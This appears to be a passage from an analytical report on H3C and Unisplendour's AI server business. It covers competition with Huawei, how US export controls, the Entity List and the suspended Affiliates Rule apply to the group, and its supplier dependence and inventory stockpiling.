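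The rivalry extends to networking, where H3C earns most of its gross profit. Huawei links the chips inside its supernodes with its own technology, UnifiedBus, which leaves no obvious place for an H3C switch. H3C has more opportunity to sell switches that connect supernodes to each other, because customers can link several Ascend 960 systems with either UnifiedBus or RoCE, which moves data directly between machines' memories over Ethernet. H3C won a China Mobile tender for RoCE switches in 2026, so it could profit from Ascend clusters even if it sold no Ascend servers.

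Other companies also offer a neutral alternative to Huawei. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai AI conference in July showed a supernode. ZTE's also fits 128 accelerators in a cabinet, and Tao's *从“堆卡”到“系统”* (2026) names ZTE's chip partners, including Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar. According to Huxiu, buyers first ask which card they will get and at what price, then test it with their own models and check that supplies will last. H3C's silence about its accelerators makes its offer harder for outsiders to judge, though customers presumably learn the details in private.

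### How much of H3C's AI business is Chinese

No published figure gives the share of H3C's AI servers that used Chinese accelerators in 2025 or 2026. Unisplendour sold about 40,000 AI servers of all kinds in 2024 and 22,000 in the first half of 2025. The summary of Unisplendour's 2025 annual report (2026) reports that H3C's revenue from Chinese enterprise and government customers rose 48.84% to RMB 65.8 billion. That category includes internet companies as well as state buyers, so its growth does not measure how far Chinese products have replaced foreign ones.

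Enflame cites IDC figures showing that about 4 million accelerators were shipped in the Chinese market in 2025, 55% from Nvidia and 41% from Chinese companies. The share of Chinese chips in H3C's servers could be well above or below 41%. Internet companies, H3C's largest source of growth, still rely heavily on Nvidia for training, while its carrier and government customers have the strongest reasons to buy Chinese chips.

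## How US export controls reach H3C

US export controls can apply to a chip or to a company. The rules that barred the H800, and the later licence requirement for the H20, depend on what the chip can do, so they affect every H3C company in China. The Entity List restricts supplies only to the organisations it names, but it can block even ordinary goods.

The controls also cover how chips are used. According to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*, a seller needs a licence for many chips, including ordinary ones, if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer by its total computing power within a limited space, so a large enough AI cluster can qualify.

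| Control | What triggers it | What it covers | Group companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced-chip rules | The chip's capabilities | Powerful accelerators and computers containing them | All in China |
| Supercomputer rule | The planned use | Many chips, including ordinary ones | Any that builds such a machine |
| Entity List | The recipient's name | All items subject to the EAR | H3C Semiconductor |
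| Footnote 4 | The recipient's name | Certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology | H3C Semiconductor |
| 50% ownership rule (suspended) | The recipient's owners | The same items as for the listed owner | None known |

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology. They cover everything that comes from the United States and some goods made elsewhere.

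### The listed chip designer

On 26 November 2021 the US government put New H3C Semiconductor Technologies on the Entity List. This H3C subsidiary is based in Chengdu, with branches in Beijing and Shanghai. It is best known for network processors, which are programmable chips that direct traffic inside routers. It does not supply the accelerators in H3C's AI servers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021) lists H3C Semiconductor and four other Chinese organisations "for their support of the military modernization of the People's Liberation Army". The bureau (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, did not describe any product or transaction behind the decision. A committee of several US departments can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can keep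 H3C Semiconductor on the list.

Anyone sending H3C Semiconductor an item subject to the EAR needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement covers American chip-design software as well as hardware, and no licence exceptions apply. It also covers transfers within China, so another H3C company may not buy an American tool and pass it on to H3C Semiconductor without a licence.

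Footnote 4 made the listing much more severe. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan or China can fall under the EAR even if it contains no American parts, because the factory used certain American technology or equipment to make it. Unisplendour confirmed in its Hong Kong draft that H3C Semiconductor has had the footnote 4 marking since 21 October 2022. H3C Semiconductor designs chips and pays others to produce them, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment.

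Before Footnote 4 applied, according to the draft, outside companies assembled and tested H3C Semiconductor's chips, and the subsidiary classified the finished chips as outside the EAR. Unisplendour says the subsidiary has not obtained anything subject to the EAR since then. If so, it has had few ways to get new advanced chips made. It is unclear whether it has found a manufacturer the rules don't cover. The listing was still in force in late April 2026, with Footnote 4 and the presumption of denial.

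### Why the listing stops at one subsidiary

BIS has traditionally treated a listed company's parents, sister companies and subsidiaries as legally separate, and the law firm Fenwick notes that restrictions from BIS lists have not historically passed down through ownership. Under the Entity List, H3C and its other subsidiaries may therefore buy whatever an unlisted Chinese company may buy, as long as it is not for H3C Semiconductor.

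The US government listed H3C's rival Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Until then, the parent's listing did not automatically cover them.

Unisplendour said in its draft that no other group company was on the Entity List. H3C, Unisplendour and New Unigroup are not known to have been added since, either to the Entity List or to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Unisplendour's 2026 half-year report and placement plan do not mention a listing in their risk sections, where investors would expect to find one. The Pentagon's list mainly limits military procurement, so being on it would not by itself stop Nvidia or Intel from selling to H3C, but it could make suppliers and banks more cautious.

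### The 50% ownership rule

In September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which would have ended this separation for many companies. Under the rule, a company automatically falls under Entity List restrictions if one or more listed companies together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The restrictions pass from an owner down to the companies it owns, so H3C Semiconductor's listing would reach only companies in which H3C Semiconductor itself held half or more. The listing would not reach H3C or Unisplendour, which are above H3C Semiconductor in the ownership chain, or its sister companies.

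The Affiliates Rule would matter more if the US government listed a company above H3C in its ownership chain. Listing Unisplendour would also cover H3C, because Unisplendour owns 87.98% of it. Without the rule, the US government would have to list H3C separately. Listing New Unigroup would not be enough to cover Unisplendour or H3C, because New Unigroup's subsidiaries own 28.00% of Unisplendour.

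The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025) and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In the meantime, according to the National Law Review, BIS has gone back to its "legally distinct" standard.

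The short extension is part of a trade truce, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China took a matching step after the eighth round of trade talks, suspending its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months from 10 November. Either government could let its measures return in January.

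The rule would probably affect H3C's sales first. Some of its customers are on the Entity List, and the rule would also cover any company those customers own by half or more. H3C would have to check who owns its buyers as well as whether the buyers themselves are on the list.

### Sales to customers on US lists

In its Hong Kong draft, Unisplendour said the group, excluding H3C Semiconductor, used some items subject to the EAR in manufacturing between January 2022 and June 2025. The group sold finished products to customers on three US lists, but the draft's summary does not name the customers or give the value of the sales.

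Some of these customers were on the Unverified List, which covers companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. Unisplendour says it obtained the end-user certificates required for these sales. Others were on the Military End-User List, which restricts specific goods, and Unisplendour says it sold them none of those.

For customers on the Entity List, the company relied on the de minimis threshold. For China, a foreign-made product can generally stay outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of its value. American parts count towards that share only if they would need a licence for export to China even when the customer is not on the Entity List.

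Suppose H3C makes a network switch in China with a market price of RMB 100,000. (These figures are invented.) It contains RMB 40,000 of American parts, but only RMB 15,000 of them would need a licence for any buyer in China. The controlled share is 15%, so H3C can sell the switch to a listed customer without a licence if no other rule applies. If the market price fell to RMB 55,000 and the parts stayed the same, the share would rise to about 27%, and H3C would need a licence.

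Unisplendour says that it calculated the share for these sales and that none exceeded the threshold. This is plausible for switches and ordinary servers, because few of their parts need a licence for China. Staying under the threshold would be harder with AI servers. Some high-performance computers have no de minimis allowance, and the October 2022 rules brought more foreign-made advanced computing products under the EAR even if they have little US content.

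Some customers on the Entity List are also marked with a footnote. A product for one of them can fall under the EAR because of the technology used to make it, however few American parts it contains. The draft's summary covers only the threshold for Entity List customers, so it does not show whether H3C also checked for this.

All of this is the company's own account, given to the best of its knowledge. Its sanctions lawyers advised only that its purchases of items subject to the EAR did not break US export controls, and they relied on the company's confirmations. There is no known US penalty against H3C over these sales, and Unisplendour's half-year report records no penalties of any kind for the first half of 2026.

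### Were H3C's components free of restrictions?

Unisplendour also wrote in the December 2025 draft that its materials and components were generally free of import tariffs and trade restrictions. The exceptions were mainly imported memory chips, which were subject to tariffs. Yet in March 2025 H3C had warned customers that its H20 supply was highly uncertain.

The most likely explanation is that the statement is about customs. It appears in a passage on import tariffs, where "trade restrictions" may mean limits on bringing goods into China, whereas US export licensing rules restrict the seller. Unisplendour added that it had no indirect supply of key components of US origin. That could also be true in the customs sense, since Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

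The amounts support this reading. Unisplendour put the affected imports at less than 0.05% of revenue in each period, or under RMB 40 million in 2024. That amount would have bought fewer than 20 H800 servers at the price Lotus agreed to, so these imports cannot include H3C's Nvidia purchases.

Another possibility is that Unisplendour was describing only the goods it had managed to buy. H3C could buy H20s without a US licence until April 2025, and any chips it failed to get would not count as purchases. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions, and a server maker buys thousands of parts that no US rule restricts.

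The statement is not good evidence, under any of these readings, that H3C had a secure supply of accelerators. In the same draft, Unisplendour named export controls among its main risks and said it was buying extra materials to reduce supply risk.

Its 2026 documents for Chinese investors are less direct about export controls. The half-year report has four risk headings (the economy, technology, operating costs and staff), and none covers the controls. Unisplendour's placement plan mentions import and trade restrictions only as a risk of operating abroad, and raw-material supply only in a list of possible challenges. Different disclosure habits in Hong Kong and Shenzhen probably explain the change, because the US restrictions were still in force.

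### Dependence on a few suppliers

Unisplendour has become more dependent on its largest suppliers while adding heavily to its stock of components and finished goods.

| Period | Largest supplier, share of purchases | Five largest suppliers | Increase in stock (RMB billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.4% | 34.8% | No figure |
| 2023 | 15.3% | 37.7% | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 13.6% | 36.0% | 8.3 |
| First half of 2025 | 18.2% | 44.2% | 6.8 |
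| First half of 2026 | No figure | No figure | 7.5 |

The largest supplier's 18.2% share probably came to between RMB 7 billion and RMB 9 billion in six months, based on the group's cost of sales and growing inventory. The draft's summary does not name the supplier. Nvidia and Intel are obvious candidates, but the figures cover the whole group, so it could also be a brand that Unisplendour's distribution business resells. That business shrank from 37% of revenue in 2022 to 23% in the first half of 2025, while computing products of the group's own design grew from 29% to 50%. The supplier's rising share therefore more likely reflects a maker of server components than a resold brand.

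The half-year report contains another sign of dependence on foreign suppliers. Group companies had guaranteed up to $2.33 billion of obligations for H3C Information Technology, the subsidiary that sold servers to Lotus. Dollar guarantees this large suggest large purchases priced in dollars, although the report does not name the creditors, who could include banks.

Unisplendour says it is responding by using more suppliers, working more closely with the main ones, and building a global logistics centre and local warehouses. A second supplier helps with memory or power units but is less help with Nvidia accelerators, because a customer's software may not run on another maker's chip.

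### What stockpiling protects

By the end of June 2026, Unisplendour's inventory had reached RMB 51.06 billion, or 47% of its total assets. Measured at cost, this was enough for about five and a half months of sales at the rate of that half-year. Part of the growth since 2023 was a precaution against supply problems, but Unisplendour also attributed it to rising demand and to finished goods for internet companies and telecom carriers. It has not disclosed how much of the inventory is accelerators.

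If a new rule stops shipments of parts to H3C, the company can keep building servers from its inventory while it looks for a substitute or redesigns the machine. But each server needs a full set of parts, so H3C cannot ship one without its accelerators, even if it has a year's supply of everything else.

The protection H3C gets from existing stock also depends on how the US government writes the rule. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 applied to Nvidia's exports, so it did not stop H3C from using H20s it already had. The rules that barred the H800 also cover transfers within China, so selling from old stock can require a licence, although US officials have little ability to check such sales.

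Chips lose value quickly when better ones arrive or customers turn away from them. If the company expects to sell its stock for less than it paid, accounting rules require it to record the loss at once. Looser US policy can cause such a loss as easily as tighter policy. For example, permission to sell the H200 in China makes H20s already in stock less attractive. Official Chinese pressure against foreign chips can have the same effect.

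The half-year write-down of RMB 676 million equalled 1.3% of the group's inventory at the end of June, but nearly a quarter of its pre-tax profit for the period. Unisplendour did not say which products had lost value, so the loss cannot be tied to Nvidia chips or to export controls.

Suppliers and banks finance much of the inventory. In the first half of 2026, Unisplendour's debt to suppliers rose from RMB 16.4 billion to RMB 26.1 billion, and its short-term borrowing rose from RMB 7.9 billion to RMB 14.4 billion. It will have to pay these debts even if it can't sell the parts in its warehouses.
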